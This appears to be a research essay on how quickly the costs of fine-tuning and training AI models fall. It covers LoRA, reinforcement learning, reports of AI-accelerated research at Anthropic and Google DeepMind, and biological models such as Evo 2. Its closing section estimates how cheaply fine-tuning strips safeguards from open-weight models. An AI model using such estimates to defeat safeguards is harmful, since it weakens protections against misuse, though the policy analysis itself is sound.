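LoRA and quantisation were already available in 2023, when *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues) surveyed research that was making fine-tuning more accessible. The paper separates methods that reduce the cost of fine-tuning from methods that let several people share that cost. The table sorts some of its examples by what each one saves.

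| Method | Main saving | Effect on FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Memory for corrections and optimiser averages | About a third fewer |
| LoRA with quantised weights | 15-fold less memory than ordinary fine-tuning | No further reduction |
| Keeping weights in ordinary computer memory | Memory on the chip | None |
| A simpler optimiser (SGD) | Memory for optimiser averages | None per step, but more spent on tuning |
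| Learning from forward passes alone | Memory for passing errors back | Fewer per pass, but usually many more passes |
| Training over the internet | Need for a data centre | None; training takes longer |

Chan and colleagues describe LoRA as one of several methods that reduce total FLOP by training fewer weights, but total FLOP depends only loosely on the number of trained weights. In their example, LoRA cut the number of trained weights in GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000. The calculation above shows that such a cut reduces FLOP by only a third.

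A better update method also can't keep producing savings every year. LoRA dates from 2021, and a 1.5-fold saving spread over the five years to 2026 is about 1.08x a year. Even a method that needed only one forward pass would take two FLOP per weight and token, so better update methods can cut the compute per token by at most a factor of 3. Newer versions of LoRA add little. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ten versions, including the original, and found that all reached about the same score once each had a suitable learning rate.

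### Is LoRA as good as full fine-tuning?

The saving from LoRA only counts if it gives the same result as full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues compared the two on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 matched comparisons, but any advantage was very small. LoRA achieved a median of 98 per cent of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss while training 3 to 13 per cent as many weights, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

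Thinking Machines Lab also found no meaningful difference on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as LoRA covered all the layers and used a learning rate about ten times higher. LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than the added weights could store. It is therefore a poor substitute for full training when the goal is to teach a model a large body of new knowledge.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a larger gap. In a test of classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 runs of each method, full fine-tuning scored 84.6 per cent and LoRA 82.6. But the study had fixed the learning rates in advance, and both turned out to be four times too high. In validation tests, this lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so poor tuning could explain the whole difference. Models with similar scores also aren't necessarily interchangeable.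 *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the weights in structurally different ways.

The evidence supports treating LoRA as nearly equivalent to full fine-tuning for ordinary jobs with a few thousand examples. But anyone who uses LoRA already has that saving, so a forecast of their costs shouldn't count it again.

### Fewer examples, or a smaller model

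Cost is also proportional to the number of training tokens, so better data could lower it by reducing how many are needed. O'Neill and colleagues built their datasets by having a model draft each answer, grading the draft, and making the model revise it until it passed. This removes contradictory examples without paying people to write answers, although generating the drafts takes compute. They found that making more than about two passes through the data did not improve judged quality and weakened the model's ability to follow general instructions. A developer who routinely makes four passes could halve the cost by stopping at two.

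There is less evidence that the number of examples needed is falling over time. Tripling the dataset from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in every experiment, on models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. The benefit depended much more on the dataset than on the size of the model, so a larger model didn't remove the need for data. The Muon optimiser gave a marginally lower loss than AdamW in fine-tuning, but no improvement in judged quality.

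Progress in pre-training lowers the cost of fine-tuning mainly through new base models. If a newer model with 8 billion weights can do the documentation job as well as the old one with 70 billion, full fine-tuning takes about 1.7 chip-hours at NVIDIA's measured speed and costs $6.70 instead of $67. The customer doesn't pay for the research or pre-training behind the smaller model, but the saving depends on somebody training that model and publishing its weights.

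How small a replacement model can be depends on whether one compares models before or after fine-tuning. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights for each token. It scored higher than the older Qwen2.5-72B on a broad set of tests. If that advantage carried over to fine-tuned work, switching models would cut the FLOP 22-fold. But O'Neill and colleagues found that a version of the newer model, after fine-tuning on their customers' tasks, performed like an ordinary Qwen3 model with about 8.5 billion weights. Compared with that ordinary model, the mixture-of-experts design cuts the FLOP 2.6-fold, and the user still needs enough memory for all 30.5 billion weights. A high test score before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a small model can replace a large one in a specialised job.

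### How much can post-training add?

Post-training can also make a small model good enough. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the compute-equivalent gains from a range of techniques. One of their examples was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Fine-tuning Toolformer took about 0.1 per cent as much compute as pre-training it.

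| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | over 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | over 13x on answering questions | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9x on many tests | none | 10x |
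| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | over 26x on mathematics | 0.05% | 200x |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10x on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5x on science, over 67x on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| Learning from human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900x on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

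Epoch AI puts the usual gain from a single technique at 5x to 30x. Davidson and colleagues took the figures from other people's published results, many of which give only a lower limit, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also specific to particular tasks. The 3,900x gain for InstructGPT mostly shows that extra pre-training is a very inefficient way to teach a model to follow instructions.

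Later estimates are also hard to turn into a rate. The 10x gain that Ho and Berg (2025) found for early reasoning models comes from one change in method, and Anthropic's estimate of 3x a year for post-training is informal.

Researchers can't fit a trend, because developers rarely publish their post-training compute. Even with more data, there might not be a single rate, since the gain from a better method may depend on scale. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning helps larger models more, and Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which better reinforcement learning methods changed the slope of the training curve.

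Even if a rate of 3x a year were reliable, it would mean that post-training can substitute for three times as much pre-training as it could a year earlier, not that fine-tuning costs a third as much. Developers could be achieving that by spending more on post-training, and the spread of reinforcement learning suggests that many are.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more

In the documentation example, the model imitates text and learns something from every token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader rewards the good ones. An answer may run to thousands of tokens but receive only one grade, right or wrong. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a model learns about 1,000 times less per token this way than by imitation. The estimate applies to a common family of methods, and a model might learn more from each answer with others.

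Reinforcement learning also uses more compute per token, because the model has to generate each answer before training on it. Generating takes about two FLOP per weight per token and full training takes six, for a total of eight. Thinking Machines Lab charges for the two steps separately. For Inkling 2 Small, generating a million tokens costs $1.00 and training on them costs $1.50, so reinforcement learning costs $2.50 per million tokens, compared with $1.50 for imitation.

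The number of answers makes a much larger difference. In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each, or 320,000 answers. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, the same run on a model with 70 billion weights would take 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about four times the documentation job. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on 5.3 million answers. On a model with 70 billion weights, a run with that many answers, averaging 5,000 tokens each, would take about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 350 times the documentation job. At the same cost per FLOP, it would cost around $24,000, and probably more, because chips usually run less efficiently when a model is generating text.

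LoRA reduces this cost only a little. Thinking Machines Lab found that it matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, because the grades carry so little information that a few weights can store it. But LoRA saves only two of the eight FLOP, or a quarter, and doesn't reduce the cost of generating the answers. Better graders and better choices of problem could save more by reducing the number of answers a model needs, but no published series tracks how quickly that number is falling.

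### The cap set by training from scratch

Cheaper pre-training also lowers the cap on what fine-tuning can cost. Nobody would pay more to fine-tune a model than to train an equally capable one from scratch, so the cap falls as pre-training gets cheaper, even if the fine-tuning job takes as many FLOP as before. The essay behind the 4.2x forecast relies on this argument, since a developer can't make an open-weight model more expensive to modify than to replace.

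For most jobs, the cap is far too high to affect the cost of fine-tuning. Training Qwen2.5-72B took about 200,000 times as much compute as the documentation job, so at the same cost per FLOP, the cap would be about $14 million and the job would cost $67. Qwen3-30B-A3B then matched the older model's test scores with one-eleventh of the training compute. That lowered the cap to about $1.3 million, but fine-tuning the older model still cost $67.

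Cheaper hardware lowers the cap and the cost of fine-tuning equally, so only algorithmic progress narrows the gap between them. If fine-tuning needs a fraction s of the compute used for pre-training, and the compute needed for pre-training falls by a factor of a each year, the gap closes after ln(1/s) ÷ ln(a) years. The table assumes that the fine-tuning job still needs as many FLOP as it does today.

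| Fine-tuning as a share of pre-training | Years at 2x a year | Years at 3x a year | Years at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the cleaned scientific text) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% (Toolformer) | 10 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.0005% (the documentation job) | 18 | 11 | 5.3 |

Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, so most of their examples belong in the lower rows. Even the large reinforcement learning run above would take only about 0.2 per cent of the compute used to train Qwen2.5-72B. The cap matters within two or three years only if fine-tuning is unusually heavy or algorithmic progress is very fast.

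Chan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they considered whether cheaper pre-training would soon make fine-tuning unnecessary. They assumed that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and that this cost would halve every nine months, the rate from image recognition. They calculated that the cost would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000. At 4.2x a year, it would take eight years. Until then, someone with $1,000 could fine-tune an existing model but not train one from scratch.

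The cap could matter much sooner if a developer deliberately made a model hard to fine-tune. Chan and colleagues cite a proof of concept by Henderson and colleagues (2023) for a method meant to make adapting a model to a chosen task as hard as starting with random weights. If the method worked perfectly, the cost of fine-tuning would start at the cap and fall at the full rate for pre-training.

The cost of full pre-training may also be the wrong cap for a narrow task. A specialised job doesn't need most of the knowledge that full pre-training provides, so a smaller model trained on a narrower set of text could be enough. If one developer's model is expensive to adapt, the customer can often spend even less by downloading a similar open-weight model and paying only to fine-tune it. The cap then falls suddenly when somebody releases a suitable model, and its new level depends on what that model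 costs to adapt.

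## Will the past rate continue?

The forecast assumes that the 3x average for 2012 to 2023 still holds. In November 2026 METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, largely because AI now helps with the research. A month earlier Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own work. Progress could also slow if compute or good data becomes scarce, or it could come in a few large jumps that a yearly average hides.

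### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

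The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

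METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic mainly use the models as assistants, and METR heard that fully autonomous work still contributes little. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these answers as very weak evidence.

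Even if the polls were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up far less than 12-fold. The post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times faster makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Engineering is only part of the labour, and research also needs compute for experiments. Faster engineering also does little to increase the progress that comes from larger training runs and from buying more data.

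METR gives two reasons why the doubling may be an overestimate. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, so part of the acceleration may be a return to normal. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when AI's help mattered less. But the pace could rise further as AI does more of the research.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, data efficiency and chip utilisation over time, which would be useful for forecasting costs. But Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the speed-up would risk giving others a road map for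 going faster. The best data on the current rate are therefore private, and even they may not settle the question, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

### From faster improvement to cheaper training

METR measured how quickly the best models improve, not how quickly the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. Converting one rate into the other requires an assumption about how scores change with compute. The simplest assumption is that the index rises by the same number of points each time effective compute grows by a given factor.

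Suppose that before the acceleration, training compute grew 4x a year and algorithms improved 3x a year, so effective compute grew 12x. If scores now rise twice as fast, effective compute must be growing 12 × 12, or 144x a year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If training compute still grows 4x a year, algorithms must be improving 36x a year.

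| Acceleration in scores | Growth of effective compute per year | Implied rate for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12x | 3x |
| 1.3-fold | 25x | 6x |
| 2-fold | 144x | 36x |
| 3-fold | 1,728x | 432x |

Only the accelerations come from METR. Anthropic's compute growth is secret, and the 3x is the old estimate for the whole field. Still, the table shows why a forecaster can't just replace 3x with 6x. If compute growth stays the same, algorithms must account for all of the acceleration, so their rate has to rise by much more than one would expect from the scores.

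I would not use 36x in a cost forecast. A developer can raise scores on easily checked tasks by training a model specifically for them or by spending more on expert-written data, but neither makes every capability cheaper to reproduce. Anthropic is also keeping the methods behind the acceleration secret, so outsiders won't benefit from them right away.

### Google DeepMind's smaller increase

iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article, describes a safety report that Google DeepMind published in October 2026 on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The company surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and found that AI research as a whole had not accelerated significantly. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human editing. Staff delegated 7.5 per cent of changes entirely to an AI agent in April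 and 11.9 per cent in September.

The report also includes an index of Gemini's performance on 92 tests. The index rose 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, about 30 per cent faster than the 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The low end of METR's range for Anthropic is also an increase of about 30 per cent. A few months of data may be too little to detect an acceleration of that size, so the result is only weak evidence that nothing changed. But it makes a doubling of the pace of progress at Google look unlikely over that period.

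Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power. If that is right, the improvement came partly from spending more, so it doesn't imply that the compute needed for older capabilities fell by a matching amount.

The head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more confident in an interview the Financial Times published at the end of November. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that he credited the faster pace of development to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help develop their successors. The lab had released more models since Argon, so the pace may have changed. But Mint's article includes no measurements of the effect, and Kavukcuoglu has reasons to emphasise it because his company is competing for customers. The October figures are better evidence, though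 they are a little old.

Progress may be speeding up at different rates in different companies. If so, the rate for the whole field would depend on which companies publish their methods and how soon competitors can copy them.

### The price of another 1 per cent

The effort behind each successful record in the NanoGPT speedrun seems to have stayed about the same since January 2025, which is some evidence that improvements are not becoming harder to find. METR estimated in July 2026 that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of labour. It found the steady effort surprising, because the easiest improvements should be found first. However, the evidence consists of interviews with two contestants and an AI model's guesses about how long each improvement took.

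METR then tested whether AI agents could do the work more cheaply. It started six long runs from a record set in March 2026 and compared the agents' improvements with those human labour would produce for the same money. The budget at which the two are equal is the agent's "expenditure horizon". The agent is better value than human labour only below that budget.

The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At $2,500 for each 1 per cent speedup, an agent with a $3,000 horizon makes training only about 1.2 per cent faster before people become better value. The apparent gains from the older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR retested their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept about 70 per cent of them.

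The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the agents. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, while the human cost covers only labour. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient but doubts that a better one would have changed the result much. The test also didn't measure people and AI working together, although Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI that way. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 may do better.

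Agents have also set official records with human partners. METR counted four such records by April 2026, all from systems that specialist teams had built for this kind of research. One of these systems, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR classified none of the ideas behind the four records as deep, but the ideas behind many recent human records were no deeper. Four cases are too few to compare agents' ideas with people's.

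An agent can make progress in this contest without deep ideas. METR credits shallow and moderate ideas with about 21x of the 31x total speed-up, or 89 per cent on a logarithmic scale. Many of these ideas applied existing research or adjusted settings. If agents can do that work cheaply, they could soon find most of the small improvements available at a given time. The pace of progress would then depend on how often somebody finds a new idea for them to build on.

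### If compute grows more slowly

Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, partly because developers have spent more, but that growth may not last. With hardware improving 1.4x a year, fourfold growth in compute requires 2.9 times more spending each year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, will spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and other initiatives in 2026. At that growth rate, its spending would reach about $1.7 trillion in 2028. Mint reports that investors are worried about the return.

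The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so any estimate of algorithmic progress that includes this growth would fall if compute grew more slowly. The advantage rises 59 per cent a year when compute grows 4.1x a year, but would rise only 26 per cent at 2x and 12 per cent at 1.4x. Slower compute growth shouldn't change a cost forecast for someone who already uses transformers.

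Compute also matters to that forecast because researchers need it to discover better methods. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, so contestants can test many ideas. But METR notes that testing a new pre-training method on one of the largest models may take millions of dollars of compute. Small experiments can help researchers choose what to test, but they can't fully replace large ones.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would lower a rate of 3x a year to about 1.7x, the square root of 3. The halving is not a measured figure, and part of the slowdown would be the automatic kind that doesn't change the cost of a fixed capability.

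AI systems that do research could make up for scarce computing hardware, but only if their discoveries outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ones. Tadepalli models a company with fixed computing hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. In this model, progress keeps accelerating if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the AI researchers, and if AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

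Progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. Predicting whether the rate will rise therefore requires knowing the current rate, on which published estimates disagree. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, which could hold back progress even if the two conditions are met.

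Naam is more sceptical in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* and thinks the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but still expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies. The dispute matters less than it seems over three years, because AI can speed up research for a while even if the feedback would eventually fade without more hardware and staff.

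METR looked for bottlenecks of this kind at Anthropic. It found no sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in the result. The finding also covers only 12 months, which is much shorter than a three- or five-year cost forecast.

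### Better data than people can write

Forethought's post argues that a shortage of data will slow progress without stopping it. So far, developers have improved their data mostly by bringing it closer to the best that people can produce. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. To go beyond that level, AI would have to create better examples than any it has seen, which takes much more compute.

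New methods would also come without the human explanations that help today's models do AI research. A model learns how transformers work from millions of blog posts, answers and pieces of code. If AI invented a replacement for transformers, nobody would have written such material about it yet, and today's models learn poorly from a handful of papers. AI could write the explanations itself, but that would take time and compute.

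According to the post, each step of progress would take perhaps 50 per cent longer as a result, though later steps would still be faster than earlier ones. If a threefold gain took 18 months instead of 12, the yearly rate would fall from 3x to about 2.1x. There is little direct evidence for this prediction, because it concerns what happens once AI can match human researchers. The post points out that data in many areas is already close to the best human work. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

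Developers recently got around one shortage. According to Forethought, the limited supply of good web text held back progress in 2025, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept the overall pace up. These limits also apply mainly to the best models. Somebody reproducing today's capabilities in 2029 won't need better data than already exists, though they may have to pay for access to it.

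### Jumps and averages

Progress can also be uneven even if its long-run average doesn't change. Anthropic's index shows how much a single model can affect a measured rate. According to the post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the score rose by about 8 points between Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. The index rises 1.9 times as fast after the split as before it if the trend is split at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it is split at Opus 4.6, the next major version.

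These are jumps in capability, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the increase came from extra compute. But the history of algorithms also looks uneven. In the MIT group's reconstruction, most of the gain since 2012 came from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text. Averaging over this history gives a smooth yearly rate that may describe very few individual years.

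The average can be misleading. Suppose that small improvements reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability by 1.5x every year, and that large discoveries, which each reduce it by another 8x, arrive once every three years on average. Over three years, small improvements give 1.5³, or about 3.4x. One discovery raises the total to 27x, the same as a steady 3x a year.

If the discoveries arrive at random, with the same chance at any time, the results vary widely:

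| Large discoveries | Chance in three years | Total fall in compute | Chance in five years | Total fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 3.4x | 19% | 7.6x |
| One | 37% | 27x | 31% | 61x |
| Two | 18% | 216x | 26% | 486x |
| Three or more | 8% | at least 1,728x | 23% | at least 3,888x |

If costs fell by a steady 3x a year, the total fall would be 27x after three years and 243x after five. In the example, there is a 37 per cent chance that the three-year fall is only an eighth of the forecast, even though the forecaster has the correct long-run average. After five years, there is an even chance that the fall is 61x or less, a quarter of the projection, and a 23 per cent chance that it is at least 16 times the projection.

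The sizes and timing are invented, and real discoveries would vary in value and take time to spread. Smaller, more frequent discoveries would keep the total closer to the smooth path. If the large discoveries mainly helped the largest training runs, published estimates could jump while someone with a small budget saved almost nothing.

Random timing also means that even a correctly measured past average can differ from the long-run rate. Over nine years, the example would produce three large discoveries on average, but there is about a one-in-five chance of one or none and nearly the same chance of five or more. A forecaster would measure a rate of 1.9x a year if there had been one discovery and 4.8x if there had been five.

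## How far does the uncertainty move a cost forecast?

The published rates of algorithmic progress imply training costs that differ by a factor of thousands after three years. The table varies the algorithmic rate and keeps hardware improving at 1.4x a year in every row but the last. The last two columns give the time until a training run that costs $10 million today would cost $100,000 and $10,000.

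| Algorithmic rate per year | Yearly fall in cost | Fall over three years | Years to $100,000 | Years to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1.4x | 2.7x | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| 1.6x | 2.24x | 11x | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 3x | 4.2x | 74x | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 10x | 14x | about 2,700x | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 20x | 28x | about 22,000x | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 3x, with flat hardware prices | 3x | 27x | 4.2 | 6.3 |

A rate of 1x means algorithms don't improve. The other rates come from the FLOP savings in the NanoGPT speedrun (1.6x), the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues (3x), Anson Ho's later best guess (10x) and Aaron Scher's estimate for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (20x).

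The results spread out over time because an error in the assumed rate compounds every year. Someone who assumes 3x a year when the true rate is 1.6x will predict a cost that is 1.9 times too low after one year, 6.6 times after three and 23 times after five. Random variation causes smaller errors because fast and slow years partly cancel. If each year's rate is typically off by a factor of 2 in a random direction, the error after four years is about 4-fold. If the long-run average, on which published estimates disagree, is off by a factor of 2, the error is 16-fold.

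Dates vary less than costs. The wait for a given fall in cost is

years = ln(fall in cost) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

With hardware improving 1.4x a year, the cost after three years varies 8,000-fold depending on the algorithmic rate, but the wait until a run costs $100,000 varies only tenfold. Most of the variation in the wait comes from the slowest rates. Raising the algorithmic rate from 1x to 1.6x shortens the wait by eight years, while raising it from 10x to 20x shortens it by only about four months. Someone who needs a date therefore benefits more from knowing whether the rate is nearer 1.6x or 3x than whether it is 20x or 60x.

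Flat hardware prices would delay the $100,000 run by about a year if algorithms improve 3x a year. Slowing algorithmic progress to 1.6x a year would delay it by two and a half years.

Pilz, Heim and Brown give two examples of falling dollar costs in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 3.8x a year. The company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 cost, a fall of 3.2x a year. Both rates are between the 1.6x and 3x rows, though two examples can't establish a trend.

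### The projection for Evo 2

The essay behind the 4.2x forecast applied it to Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA, and estimated that Evo 2 cost about $10 million to train. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a model with 40 billion weights, trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. By the usual rule, this took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. NVIDIA says the training used 2,048 H100 chips, and *RAGenome* (2026), a paper on a rival design, says it took several months. At $3 an hour per chip, two months would cost $9 million and three months $13.5 million, so $10 million is a reasonable estimate.

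The essay projects that at 4.2x a year the cost would fall below $100,000 in about 4 years and below $10,000 in about 6. At that rate it would take 3.2 and 4.8 years. Rounding up to whole years would give 4 and 5, which doesn't explain the 6. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year with no hardware improvement would give 4.2 and 6.3, so the author may have left hardware out by mistake. The error is about a year, which is less than the difference between the 1.6x and 3x rows.

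### Do rates from language models apply to biology?

Evo 2 differs from the language models behind the 3x rate in design as well as data. Its design, StripedHyena 2, replaces much of the transformer with convolutions, which need less computation to combine information from different positions. Brixi and colleagues report that, at Evo 2's size, StripedHyena 2 trains up to 1.3 times as fast as an optimised transformer on passages of 16,000 letters and up to 3 times as fast on passages of a million.

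Newer DNA models appear more efficient, but the size of the gain depends on the test. BestHub's *dnaHNet Boosts Inference Speed 3× and Cuts Genomic Learning Cost*, a summary of a research paper, reports that StripedHyena 2 needs about 3.75 times as much compute as a newer design called dnaHNet. The experiments used about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/20,000 of Evo 2's training compute, so the gain could be quite different at Evo 2's scale.

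*Beyond Conditional Computation* (2026) describes a much larger saving in compute on narrower tasks. Its model, Gengram-10B, uses 2.87 billion weights for each token and trained on 200 billion tokens. That implies about 650 times fewer training FLOP than Evo 2, yet Gengram-10B was better at telling primate DNA from that of other mammals. But Evo 2 can also generate sequences as long as a small genome, and a good score at classifying DNA doesn't mean anyone can reproduce this ability with a 650th of the compute.

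Comparisons of protein models give an even wider range. *Cramming Protein Language Model Training in 24 GPU Hours* reports that a model trained for one day on one chip predicted how well altered proteins work about as accurately as a model with 3 billion weights that took over 15,000 times as many chip-hours. Extra compute does little for scores on such tests, so this doesn't mean that algorithms improved 15,000-fold. On some of the tests, ESM-2 protein models perform best at 650 million weights and get worse at larger sizes.

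The same problem affects a comparison in *Is Bigger Always Better?*, a paper from Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Mila's AMPLIFY model competed with an ESM-2 model that had 43 times as many weights and took 17 times as much compute to train. The larger model may have wasted much of its compute, so the 17x gain probably overstates how much the methods improved.

Smaller models suggest slower progress. *ProtModernBERT* (Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues, 2026) updated the design of ProtBERT, a protein model from 2020, and roughly matched its performance with a tenth of the compute. Over six years, that is a gain of about 1.5x a year. But an ESM-2 model from 2022 with 150 million weights still usually scored best, and by the paper's estimate it took only about 1.6 times as much compute as the new model. These figures are rough, because the paper gives the new model's training compute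 as 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while the model's size and token count imply only about 1.2 × 10²⁰.

When Martínez and colleagues trained each design on the final tasks from random weights, ESM-2's lead shrank. The lead therefore probably came from ESM-2's earlier training rather than its design. Data also mattered for Evo 2. Brixi and colleagues found that training on long stretches of raw genomes from plants, animals and other complex organisms gave poor results, because most of that DNA does not code for proteins. They therefore gave more weight to DNA in and around genes.

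Adding more data can help, as well as selecting it better. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* describes models trained on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Their predictions improved as the database grew, though not every year, and the study found no sign that the gains were levelling off. How quickly biological models improve may therefore depend partly on how quickly laboratories add useful sequences. But Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, found diminishing returns from larger models and a plateau in training loss.

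This evidence doesn't support a precise yearly rate for biology. For Evo 2's general ability to predict DNA, yearly rates of 1.6x and 3x are both defensible, which puts the $100,000 run between 3.2 and 5.7 years away. Someone who needs only one narrow skill could reach that cost much sooner and might not need to pre-train a model at all. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that 253 of 1,196 recent biological models, about one in five, are fine-tuned versions of existing ones.

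### What must a safeguard cost to undo?

If undoing an open-weight model's safeguard must still cost $10,000 in three years, then today it must cost $10,000 multiplied by the factor by which costs fall over those three years. The table compares this required cost with the cost of training an equivalent of Evo 2 from scratch after three years.

| Algorithmic rate | Required cost of undoing the safeguard today | Cost of training from scratch after three years |
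|---|---|---|
| 1x | $27,000 | $3.6 million |
| 1.6x | $112,000 | $890,000 |
| 3x | $741,000 | $135,000 |
| 10x | $27 million | $3,600 |
| 20x | $220 million | $460 |

The essay rounds the requirement at 3x to $700,000. At 10x or 20x, no safeguard on Evo 2 could meet the target, because nobody would pay $27 million to undo a safeguard when training a new model costs $10 million. The target becomes impossible once total costs fall by more than 10x a year. If hardware contributes 1.4x a year, that happens when the algorithmic rate is above about 7x.

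However, $700,000 is probably too high a requirement if algorithms do improve 3x a year. People undo safeguards by fine-tuning, and most algorithmic progress doesn't make it cheaper to fine-tune a given model. The two ways around a safeguard therefore get cheaper at different rates:

cost after t years = the smaller of F ÷ 1.4^t and P ÷ (1.4 × a)^t

F is today's cost of undoing the safeguard, P is today's cost of training an equivalent model, and a is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. With P at $10 million and a at 3, an F of $27,000 is enough for undoing the safeguard to still cost $10,000 after three years, when training from scratch would cost $135,000. F would need to be higher if people found ways to undo safeguards with less training, or if chips got cheaper faster than 1.4x a year.

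Undoing the best published safeguard cost far less than either figure. The essay estimates the cost at about $200 for a language model with 7 billion weights, less than a hundredth of $27,000.

### How fast would a compute threshold have to fall?

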